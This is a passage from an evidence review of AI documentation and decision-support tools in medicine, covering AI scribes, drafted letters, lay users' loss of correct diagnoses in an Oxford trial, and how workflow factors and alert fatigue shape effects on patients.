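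*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a much larger observational study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, points the same way. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. Per 8 hours of scheduled patient care, documentation time fell by 16 minutes and total time in the record by 13. After-hours work fell by only 3 minutes, which could be due to chance.

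After-hours work did fall in a Massachusetts programme where a human scribe reviewed and finalised the AI's draft (I.M. Matters, 2025). The study wasn't randomised, but the result fits the equation above. Clinicians save more time when someone else does much of the checking, although the health system has to pay that person.

#### Burnout and errors

In the UCLA trial, scores on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, relative to the control arm. The two scribes had similar benefits on this scale, although only Nabla clearly saved time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Consultant360 reports that exhaustion and disengagement improved in that trial but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

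Writing notes may have become less tiring without becoming much faster. However, the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who want to keep a tool may describe their work more favourably. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimated the range of effects to expect in a new setting (the prediction interval). For burnout, that range included the possibility of no benefit.

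Errors are harder to judge from these trials. UCLA's physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. These ratings aren't an error rate, because physicians can't report the errors they miss, and omissions are especially easy to miss since nothing in the draft looks wrong.

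Afshar and Baumann used a language model to grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.97 for combining information from different sources. These are good scores, but a few notes could be dangerous without lowering the average much. The researchers also monitored the scribe for changes in performance, because its vendor could update it without notice.

### Drafted letters and replies

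*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) measured both the time spent on letters and their quality in a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Of the 21 physicians randomized, 17 completed the trial. Each prepared a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six simulated eye patients. Eight physicians edited drafts from a language model, and nine wrote the documents themselves from similar templates.

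Physicians with drafts took 59 seconds less on each summary, but the interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 more, so the difference could be due to chance. On referrals they took 53 seconds longer, with an interval from 7 seconds less to 113 more. A simpler analysis found both differences statistically significant, but it did not account for each physician writing several documents, so the more cautious analysis is better.

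Without a draft, physicians took roughly seven and a half minutes to write a summary and less than three to write a referral. They wrote the referral straight after the summary, when they already knew the case, which may have left little time for a draft to save. Another reason may be, as Takayama and colleagues suggest, that referrals vary more in style, so a draft based on a fixed template needs more rewriting.

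The extra time spent on referrals may have led to better letters. Eye specialists who didn't know how each letter was written gave the edited drafts 8.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the physicians' own letters and 5.3 for unedited drafts. Only one specialist rated each case, so we can't tell how closely a second would have agreed.

#### Faster writing in Freiburg

At the University of Freiburg's eye clinic, a tool suggested how to continue sentences as physicians typed the conclusions of discharge letters. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, followed 27 junior physicians for 12 months, without randomizing them. The 11 who kept using the tool went from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, a gain of 7.2, while the other 16 gained 2.6.

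Words per minute is a poor measure of time saved. A physician who writes a 100-word letter in two and a half minutes writes 40 words per minute. If accepted suggestions lengthen the letter to 120 words in the same time, the speed rises to 48, but the physician has saved no time. The timing also excluded anything after the last keystroke, when a physician might read the letter through. Heilmeyer and colleagues say their results aren't direct evidence of less time per document.

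Senior physicians reviewed every letter and sent some back for changes. The average number of review rounds fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among the tool's users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. These figures give no sign that the tool created more work for the reviewers, though the number of rounds is only a rough measure of whether a letter is correct.

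#### Replies to patients

Replies to patients' messages are often short, so a tool that drafts them can save little writing time. In a study published in 2024, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues compared physicians at UC San Diego Health who received AI-drafted replies with physicians who didn't. Those with drafts spent about 22% more time reading, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. Their replies were about 18% longer, and the time they spent writing did not clearly change. The physicians weren't randomized, but enthusiasm for the tool would probably have made the results look better.

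### Why volunteers' results look better

Thirteen of the 16 physicians in Freiburg's control group had tried the tool and stopped using it. The study therefore mostly compared physicians who found the tool worth keeping with physicians who did not. A tool that helped 11 physicians and wasted the time of 13 others could look good in this comparison. In a randomized trial, all 24 would normally count as users, including the 13 who stopped using it.

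In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared 125 volunteers at the University of Chicago who used a scribe with 478 clinicians who didn't. They tried to correct for self-selection by weighting the groups to match on specialty, sex, past time on notes and other characteristics. The volunteers spent 15.9% less time on notes per appointment, a larger reduction than either scribe achieved at UCLA. However, the weighting couldn't account for how keen a clinician was to use a scribe. The researchers also excluded volunteers who signed up but never used the scribe, who presumably saved no time.

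Clinicians who used the scribe in more than 80% of appointments cut their median time on notes by 3.7 minutes, while those who used it in fewer than 18% saw no change. More use may save more time, or clinicians may use the scribe more when it suits their work.

Clinicians may also volunteer when they are unusually far behind, and would have caught up somewhat without the tool. The Chicago volunteers' median time to complete a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours before the pilot to 17.3 hours during it, but the weighted comparison found no difference between users and non-users.

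Surveys of volunteers are even less reliable. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with Abridge's scribe. The study had no control group, only 60% of participants completed both surveys, and the answers weren't anonymous. Abridge sent out the surveys at most sites. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours per week outside clinic, but computer logs showed that the heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes per day writing notes.

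Observational studies don't always find larger effects than trials. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone who received a scribe, whether or not they used it, and found a saving of 16 minutes, or about 10%, close to Nabla's in the UCLA trial. The randomized Wisconsin trial found a slightly larger saving, 20 minutes, but it admitted only clinicians willing to use the scribe. The UCLA trial also recruited volunteers, through emails and referrals from department leaders, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper. Randomization doesn't make volunteers typical of all clinicians, so a hospital that gives everyone a scribe should probably expect a somewhat smaller saving.

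### What an exam score would have predicted

Exam scores are a poor guide to which of these tools will help most. A score of 97% doesn't measure how long a note takes to write, how often clinicians will use the tool or how long they will spend checking it. At most, it could have ruled out a model that misunderstands medical terms. This is consistent with the weak correlation Kim and Yoon found for extracting information from text, a task close to what these tools do.

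The developers of the letter-writing tools didn't look for the most knowledgeable model either. The Kyoto team chose a small one, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, because it responds quickly and the task only required finding facts in the record and putting them into a template. The Freiburg team also used a small model, which they had trained on about 80,000 of the hospital's own letters. That training probably taught it more about what a Freiburg eye specialist would write next than exam questions would have.

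Most human scribes have no medical degree and would probably fail the licensing exam, but in one study they seem to have saved physicians more time than AI scribes did. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, reviewed more than 198,000 emergency department visits and found that human scribes reduced physicians' documentation time by about 3.3 minutes per note, and AI scribes by 1.6. The visits weren't randomized, so the comparison is rough.

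## Finding where correct answers are lost between model and user

In the trials with doctors, only part of a model's lead over unassisted doctors, from an eighth to nearly nine-tenths, carried over to the final answers of doctors who used it. To see where the rest is lost, researchers need a record of what the user typed, what the model replied and what the user then decided. One of the most detailed such records comes from a randomized study at the University of Oxford, in which the users were members of the public.

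### Ten scenarios, three models and a control arm

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

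Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

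The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control arm. People in the control arm could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each arm.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions:

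| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer from users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control arm | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. For each of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the model users were right, a little under half of the control group were. The paper's abstract describes the model users as "no better than the control group", which understates how poorly they did on this question.

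About 43% of answers on the level of care were right, with no clear difference between the arms. The models could help less with this task because even alone they chose the right level only 56.3% of the time. That accuracy seems typical of the task. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Naming conditions is a better place to look for lost answers, because the models alone got nearly all of them right.

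It isn't clear why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were on the doctors' list, so some users may have trusted a wrong suggestion and stopped looking. Another possible reason is that health websites let people compare several conditions side by side. The study didn't test either explanation.

### Facts that users left out

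In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, a rate roughly 20 to 30 percentage points lower than when they received the full scenario. To find out why, Bean and colleagues closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of these users added symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own initiative, but the other nine never did. For example, one user with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about a pain but left out its location, severity and frequency, all of which can point to gallstones.

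Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. One user seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the study was British.

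In Bean and colleagues' most alarming example, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the users had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, the classic sign of such a bleed, so a missing fact may explain part of the difference. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because both users had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which need urgent attention whether or not they began suddenly.

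### Suggestions that users did not pick

A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers, so at most about half of the users who saw one could have included it in their answer. The true share is probably a little lower, because some users may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

Users without medical training could hardly tell which of the models' suggestions were right. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and users listed 1.33 in their final answers. A user who kept 1.33 of the 2.21 suggestions at random would keep a single correct one about 60% of the time, and users apparently chose no better than this. Of the conditions in users' answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than the 34.0% of those the models had suggested.

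The scoring rule may also have inflated the models' scores. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong conditions were not penalised. If the models listed more conditions than people did when asked the same question, they had more chances to name a relevant one. Part of the fall from 94.9% to a third could therefore reflect shorter lists rather than worse judgement. List length can't explain why the control arm beat the model users, unless the control arm also wrote longer lists than they did.

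When the researchers asked people to justify their choices, two seem to have judged the model as they would a person. One said it "seemed pretty confident", but the ChatGPT Health test found that confidence is a poor guide. Interviews in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that people use such tools to gather and analyse information, but combine it and make the final decision themselves. When a model presents three possibilities and leaves the user to choose, the user therefore has to do the part of the job that needs the most medical knowledge.

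### Exam questions as a predictor

The Oxford team also checked whether simpler tests could have predicted these results. They scored the three models on the 236 MedQA questions they found that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. This gave each model an exam score for each scenario, 30 in all, to compare with the results of the people who had used that model.

The models' exam scores were higher than users' success rates at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than users' accuracy in choosing the level of care in 26. The models mostly passed the 60% mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated.

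Kim and Yoon found a correlation of 0.59 between MedQA and clinical tasks when the models answered alone. The Oxford result suggests that even this moderate link can disappear once people use the model, though the comparison is rough. Some of the exam scores come from very few questions (6 for tinnitus and 10 for the bleed around the brain), and chance in such small samples weakens any correlation. With three models, the study also provides little evidence on whether a model with a better overall exam score would help users more. It does show that users may fail to recognise a disease even when the model scores highly on questions about it.

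### Simulated users as a predictor

A more promising shortcut is to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models in everyday language. They ran each pairing of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Real users named a relevant condition about a third of the time and chose the right level of care 43% of the time. The models alone had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss, but it made the models look far more helpful than they were to real users.

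The simulation was optimistic, and it also barely showed which scenarios would cause trouble for real users. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average, and for two of the three models the margin of error was at least as large as that increase. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real users' scores.

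The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people vary in what they notice, how they describe it and what they believe afterwards. A prompt can't remove GPT-4o's medical knowledge, so its simulated patients may have mentioned the right symptoms and recognised the right suggestion more often than laypeople would.

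This result comes from one simulator with one prompt, and a newer model adjusted to match real transcripts might do better. The Oxford team has published its conversations, so others can try this. Until someone shows that a simulator predicts real users' results, its scores are best treated as another measure of the model alone. The same caution applies to HealthBench, because models generated most of its conversations.

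### Splitting the loss into steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and real use contributes to the loss. They started from the models' own score and changed one condition at a time:

| Who describes the case and who answers | Relevant condition named | Loss |
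|---|---|---|
| Doctors describe the case, the model answers | 95% | – |
| Patients describe the case in one message, the model answers | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients describe the case over several turns, the model answers | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients talk to the model and give the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the conditions changed in the two middle rows "task assumptions." A benchmark that supplies a complete, doctor-written case in a single message rests on the assumption that real users will do much the same. Anyone with a sample of real conversations can check this assumption, and benchmark designers can correct for it by using patients' own messages and several turns.

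The last row concerns the assumption that the user's decision will match the model's answer, which Raman and colleagues call an outcome assumption. Researchers can't test this from conversations alone, because they also need to know what the user did afterwards. Another outcome assumption is that a convenient measure can stand in for the one that matters, as when a study measures health workers' opinions of the advice instead of whether treatment was correct. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, and that closing the rest requires studying people's behaviour.

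The models did worse over several turns than with a single message, which is surprising because more turns give the user more chances to supply missing facts. Judging from the transcripts, this may be partly because users steered the conversation towards narrow questions and models sometimes moved away from a good first answer. A user may also stop before the model has offered any diagnosis.

#### Why the order matters

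The size of each loss depends on which condition changes first. Suppose the model scores 90% (an invented figure) when doctors describe the case over several turns. Moving to several turns first lowers the score by only 5 points. Switching from doctors' to patients' descriptions afterwards lowers it from 90% to 64%, a loss of 26 points instead of the 12 in the table. Several turns may lower the score much more when a patient is typing than when a doctor is.

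Raman and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the two task assumptions together account for 31 lost points in either order. That is true as long as both come before the user's decision. The even split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on the order. In their figures, users gave a relevant condition about 53% as often as the model did (34 ÷ 64). If users had chosen equally well from the model's answers to the full case, they would have scored about 50% (0.53 × 95%). The user's decision would then account for 45 of the 61 lost points and the task assumptions for only 16.

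The 64% is also slightly lower than the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues report for the same conversations, and Raman and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using the average of Bean and colleagues' figures, 69%, would shift about 5 points of the loss from the task assumptions to the user's decision. "About half" is therefore a loose estimate from a single study, whose 2024 models and British volunteers may not be typical.

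For someone who wants to improve the result, it is more useful to multiply the steps than to add them:

0.95 × (64 ÷ 95) × (34 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.34

If users conveyed every fact but still chose as badly, 50% of their answers would contain a relevant condition, only slightly more than in the control arm. If they chose perfectly but still left out as much, 64% would. Both estimates assume that fixing one problem leaves the other unchanged, but a model with all the facts might also give a shorter, more definite answer that users would find easier to follow.

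### Studies of users with newer models

The Oxford study tested models from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models may do better, but say it's unclear whether the gains would reach real users. More medical knowledge would not help much with naming conditions, because the old models already scored 95% when given the full scenario. A newer model could help by asking better questions, sticking to a correct answer and making clear which suggestion matters most. Current models may well do all of this better, and a few studies have tested some of these skills with real users.

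The largest is Google's June 2025 to April 2026 test of an experimental symptom checker in the Fitbit app (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, *SymptomAI*, 2026). Unlike the Oxford participants, the 13,917 users described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot. The basic version used Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions on how to run the conversation, so users decided what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. Some asked a doctor's standard questions about when the symptoms began, where they were and what made them worse, while others asked questions the model chose.

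All four interviewing versions beat the basic one. In 77.5% of cases with the standard questions, the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the one given by the user's own clinician. The rate was 72.1% when the chatbot chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average advantage over the basic version of 27.57%, but don't make clear whether this is a relative difference or one in percentage points. The advantage is large either way, since the basic version would have scored about 59% if the difference is relative and about 47% if it is in percentage points.

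This is good evidence that a model can recover many of the facts users leave out if it asks for them. The evidence is weaker because only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases, and about 26,000 people who enrolled never completed a conversation. If long interviews drove away people with vague complaints, the remaining cases would have been easier to diagnose.

The Fitbit study scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether users picked the right one. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Breda and colleagues showed the conversations to clinicians, whose own lists were less accurate than the chatbot's, but these clinicians couldn't ask the patients anything.

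People seem to like it when a model asks them questions before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who had their own health questions. Participants valued a model that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns, and rated it more helpful than an ordinary one. Google offered a second study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), to 5,960 US adults. Participants who prepared for a doctor's appointment with a structured assistant felt ready and confident about what to ask more often than those who used a plain chatbot. Independent clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive.

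Neither study measured whether people made better decisions, and feeling helped is weak evidence that they did. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions. The Nigerian health workers also felt helped far more often than the examining physicians saw an improvement.

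The trial closest to the Oxford design took place in China between April and July 2025. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, it enrolled 6,360 laypeople, who each read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, and then tried again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Its main measures are whether the right diagnosis is among the person's top three and whether they choose the right level of care. The entry gives no results. It says the researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes with the model or under three minutes with the search engine. Hasty participants are therefore more likely to remain in the search group, which could make the model look better.

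There is fairly good evidence that newer designs lose fewer of the user's facts, but these studies don't establish that users now choose better among a model's suggestions, or that they do better than people without a model. The tests of ChatGPT Health and its rivals can't settle this either, because they included no real users. A repeat of the Oxford study would also have a stronger control group, because people who search for symptoms today often get a language model's answer without asking for one, whereas few search results in 2024 came with an AI-written summary.

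### Which losses should be smaller for clinicians

Clinicians probably leave out fewer important facts than lay users when they describe a case to a model. A doctor knows to ask whether a headache came on suddenly and puts the answer in the first line of the prompt. Many can also paste in test results or let the software read the patient's record. In the trials with simulated cases, doctors were given the full text of each case, so they could still omit facts from their prompts but didn't have to discover them.

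In a clinic they can do both, and training makes a difference. In Nigeria, the model gave better advice about tests when a physician described the patient, so the health workers' ability to describe a patient may be closer to that of the Oxford volunteers than to that of a hospital specialist.

There is less reason to expect that clinicians will pick the right suggestion. In the French kidney trial, GPT-5's diagnosis didn't depend on what the doctors told it, yet when GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 48% of their wrong answers. That is close to the share of correct suggestions that the Oxford users passed on. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the specialists had already committed to an answer, unlike the volunteers, and the kidney cases were much harder. But expertise didn't remove the problem. In Nigeria, health workers followed good and bad recommendations at almost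 the same rate.

Doctors and laypeople probably miss correct suggestions for different reasons. A layperson lacks the knowledge to judge between three conditions, while a doctor has that knowledge but already has a diagnosis in mind and good reason to trust it, since it's usually right. More medical training helps people judge the suggestions, but it could also make them more likely to dismiss a correct one that conflicts with their own diagnosis.

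Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and follow a model when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made 16 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Urging doctors to follow a model more often would therefore recover some correct answers but also introduce some errors. The balance would depend on how often the model is wrong when doctors disagree with it.

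## Estimating an effect from the features of the workflow

A hospital that knows a model's exam score still has to estimate what the model would change for its own patients. For decision support such as the Kenyan tool, the estimate is a chain of factors multiplied together, minus any harm:

> failures averted = bad outcomes that a better decision could avert × chance that the tool speaks up × chance that its advice is right on the information it gets × uptake × chance that the change alters the outcome − failures caused by wrong advice that clinicians adopt

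Uptake is the share of advice that clinicians act on. An exam tests only one of the multiplied factors, the chance that the advice is right, and only on cases described in full.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have bad outcomes, 8 of them because of a decision that someone could have corrected. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores harm for now.

| Step | Factor | Patients remaining |
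|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes due to a correctable decision | – | 8 |
| The tool comments on the decision | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| The advice is right | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| The clinician acts on it | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| The change alters the outcome | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The tool prevents 1.7 failures per 1,000 patients. If a better model raised the chance of correct advice from 0.9 to 0.99, it would make a tenth as many errors, but the tool would prevent only 0.2 more failures. If clinicians acted on 80% of the advice instead of 50%, the tool would prevent 1.0 more. The second change helps more because the chance of correct advice is already close to its maximum of 1, while the share of advice that clinicians act on could double.

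The estimate should use the model's accuracy on the cases that clinicians get wrong, which may be lower than its overall accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's own answer before showing them the answer from CORA, a system that cites its sources. CORA was right in about 88% of the 736 decisions, but in only 171 (80%) of the 215 where the physician's own answer was wrong, probably because some questions were hard for both.

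### How large a trial would need to be

The number of patients a trial needs in each arm depends on the failure rate without the tool (p₁) and with it (p₂):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 18.27:

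n = 7.84 × 0.03754 / 0.001728² ≈ 98,600 patients per arm

The same formula gives about 2,300 patients per arm for the halving that Agweyu and colleagues designed the Kenyan trial to detect. Detecting an effect about a sixth as large therefore requires more than 40 times as many patients.

These numbers don't yet account for the clustering of patients by clinician. If a trial randomizes clinicians, its sample size must be multiplied by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of the same clinician's patients are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. On those assumptions, the example would need about 148,000 patients per arm, treated by more than 1,600 clinicians.

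Recruiting more patients from the same clinicians would not solve this problem, because the design effect grows with m. Even with unlimited patients, each arm would need about 550 clinicians, and the Kenyan trial had about 50. A trial could avoid this problem by randomizing visits, so that each clinician sometimes has the tool and sometimes doesn't. Agweyu and colleagues rejected this design because what clinicians learned from the tool could affect their other visits.

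Detecting the extra 0.2 failures averted by the more accurate model would take a trial with over 9 million patients per arm. A trial that large is unrealistic, so a hospital has to estimate the improvement's effect on patients from the separate factors.

### Which features researchers have varied

Each factor depends on features of the workflow. The evidence is stronger for features that researchers have varied deliberately than for those they can only judge by comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

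| Feature | What it mainly changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the information | Accuracy of the advice | Experiments, mostly scoring the model's answers |
| Whether advice arrives unasked | Chance the tool speaks up, uptake | Randomized for a pop-up, but not with a language model |
| Number of alerts | Uptake | Inferred from surveys and comparisons |
| Exposure to wrong advice | Harm | Randomized on simulated cases |
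| Reluctance to accept right advice | Uptake | Measured in experiments, causes uncertain |
| What the control arm already has | Correctable decisions | Inferred by comparing trials |
| Available tests and treatments | Chance that a change alters the outcome | Inferred from interviews and context |

### Who gathers the information

A model can only advise on the information it receives. Models did worse in the Oxford study when members of the public described the case, and in Nigeria when health workers described it.

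*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test of a tool that helps doctors gather information. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the tool listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Its only input was the conversation, so it had no information about the patient beyond what the doctor had drawn out.

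The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). It seems a model can help even when the doctor has to collect the facts. But the study can't show how much of the gain came from better questions, because no group saw the suggested diagnoses without the suggested questions. The cases were also chosen to be difficult, and doctors in the control condition couldn't look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

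### Whether the advice arrives unasked

The strongest evidence on this feature comes from a system that isn't a language model. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of displaying a warning from a statistical model that uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. In 596 visits to neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center where the estimated risk was at least 2%, the researchers randomly displayed the warning either as a pop-up or as a small notice in the patient's summary panel that opened the same message if the clinician hovered over it.

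Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. The prediction and the message were the same in both groups, so the difference is due to the display. Even a highly accurate model would have changed very little if its predictions had appeared only in the notice.

However, clinicians documented an assessment in only 22% of the pop-up visits, about half of those in which they had decided to do one. The trial also does not show that the pop-up prevented any harm, because the researchers recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the next 30 days.

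If clinicians must ask for advice, the tool helps only when they realise they might need it. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the first version of AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, which clinicians ran by pressing a button. They used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although monthly use rose from 4% to 47%. Interviews suggested that clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Mistakes in those cases may be the most likely to go uncorrected.

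If the chance that the tool gives advice is 0.217 rather than 0.8, the tool in the example would avert about 0.5 failures per 1,000 instead of 1.7. The true number could be higher if clinicians ask mainly about the cases they would otherwise get wrong, or lower if overconfidence stops them from asking about those cases.

*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a before-and-after study, also supports interrupting clinicians. After a pop-up for sinus infections went live, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge the pop-up. The study had no randomized control group, but the use of other supportive care, which the pop-up didn't target, barely changed, and a general improvement in care would probably have affected that too.

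The timing of advice may also matter. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's advice before making their own assessment scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1% to 16%) than doctors who saw it afterward, although their total scores were similar. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive before a doctor has reached a conclusion. If so, showing advice first could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

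### Alert fatigue

A pop-up works by interrupting, and clinicians who are interrupted too often stop paying attention, a problem called alert fatigue. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per hospital admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, and the centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

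Override rates are an unreliable measure of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, comes at the wrong moment or doesn't apply to the patient. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Many of these overrides may have been sensible, but the counts don't show whether the clinicians followed through.

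There is less evidence that more alerts cause clinicians to ignore them. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in which UK hospital nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study collected data at only one point in time and relied partly on nurses' own reports, and nurses on busier wards may both receive more alerts and be less attentive. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* attributed alert fatigue to the timing and relevance of alerts as well as their number. One described opening a chart for another purpose and quickly dismissing the alerts that appeared.

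Other pop-ups may therefore not get the 42% response that Walsh and colleagues found. Their system flagged only 8% of visits and showed the pop-up in half of those. A language model that can comment on every diagnosis, test and prescription could interrupt far more often.

More frequent alerts can reduce the benefit. Suppose the clinic in the example lowers the alert threshold, so that the tool issues alerts for 95% of correctable decisions instead of 80%, but the extra alerts reduce uptake from 0.5 to 0.35. The tool then prevents 1.4 failures per 1,000 instead of 1.7.

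### Automation bias

Automation bias determines much of the eventual harm. To measure it, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the advice. Barone and colleagues propose counting overreliance only when a clinician accepts bad advice and changes an acceptable decision to an unacceptable one. Counting how often clinicians agree with a model's wrong advice would include mistakes they would have made anyway.

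#### Trials with planted errors

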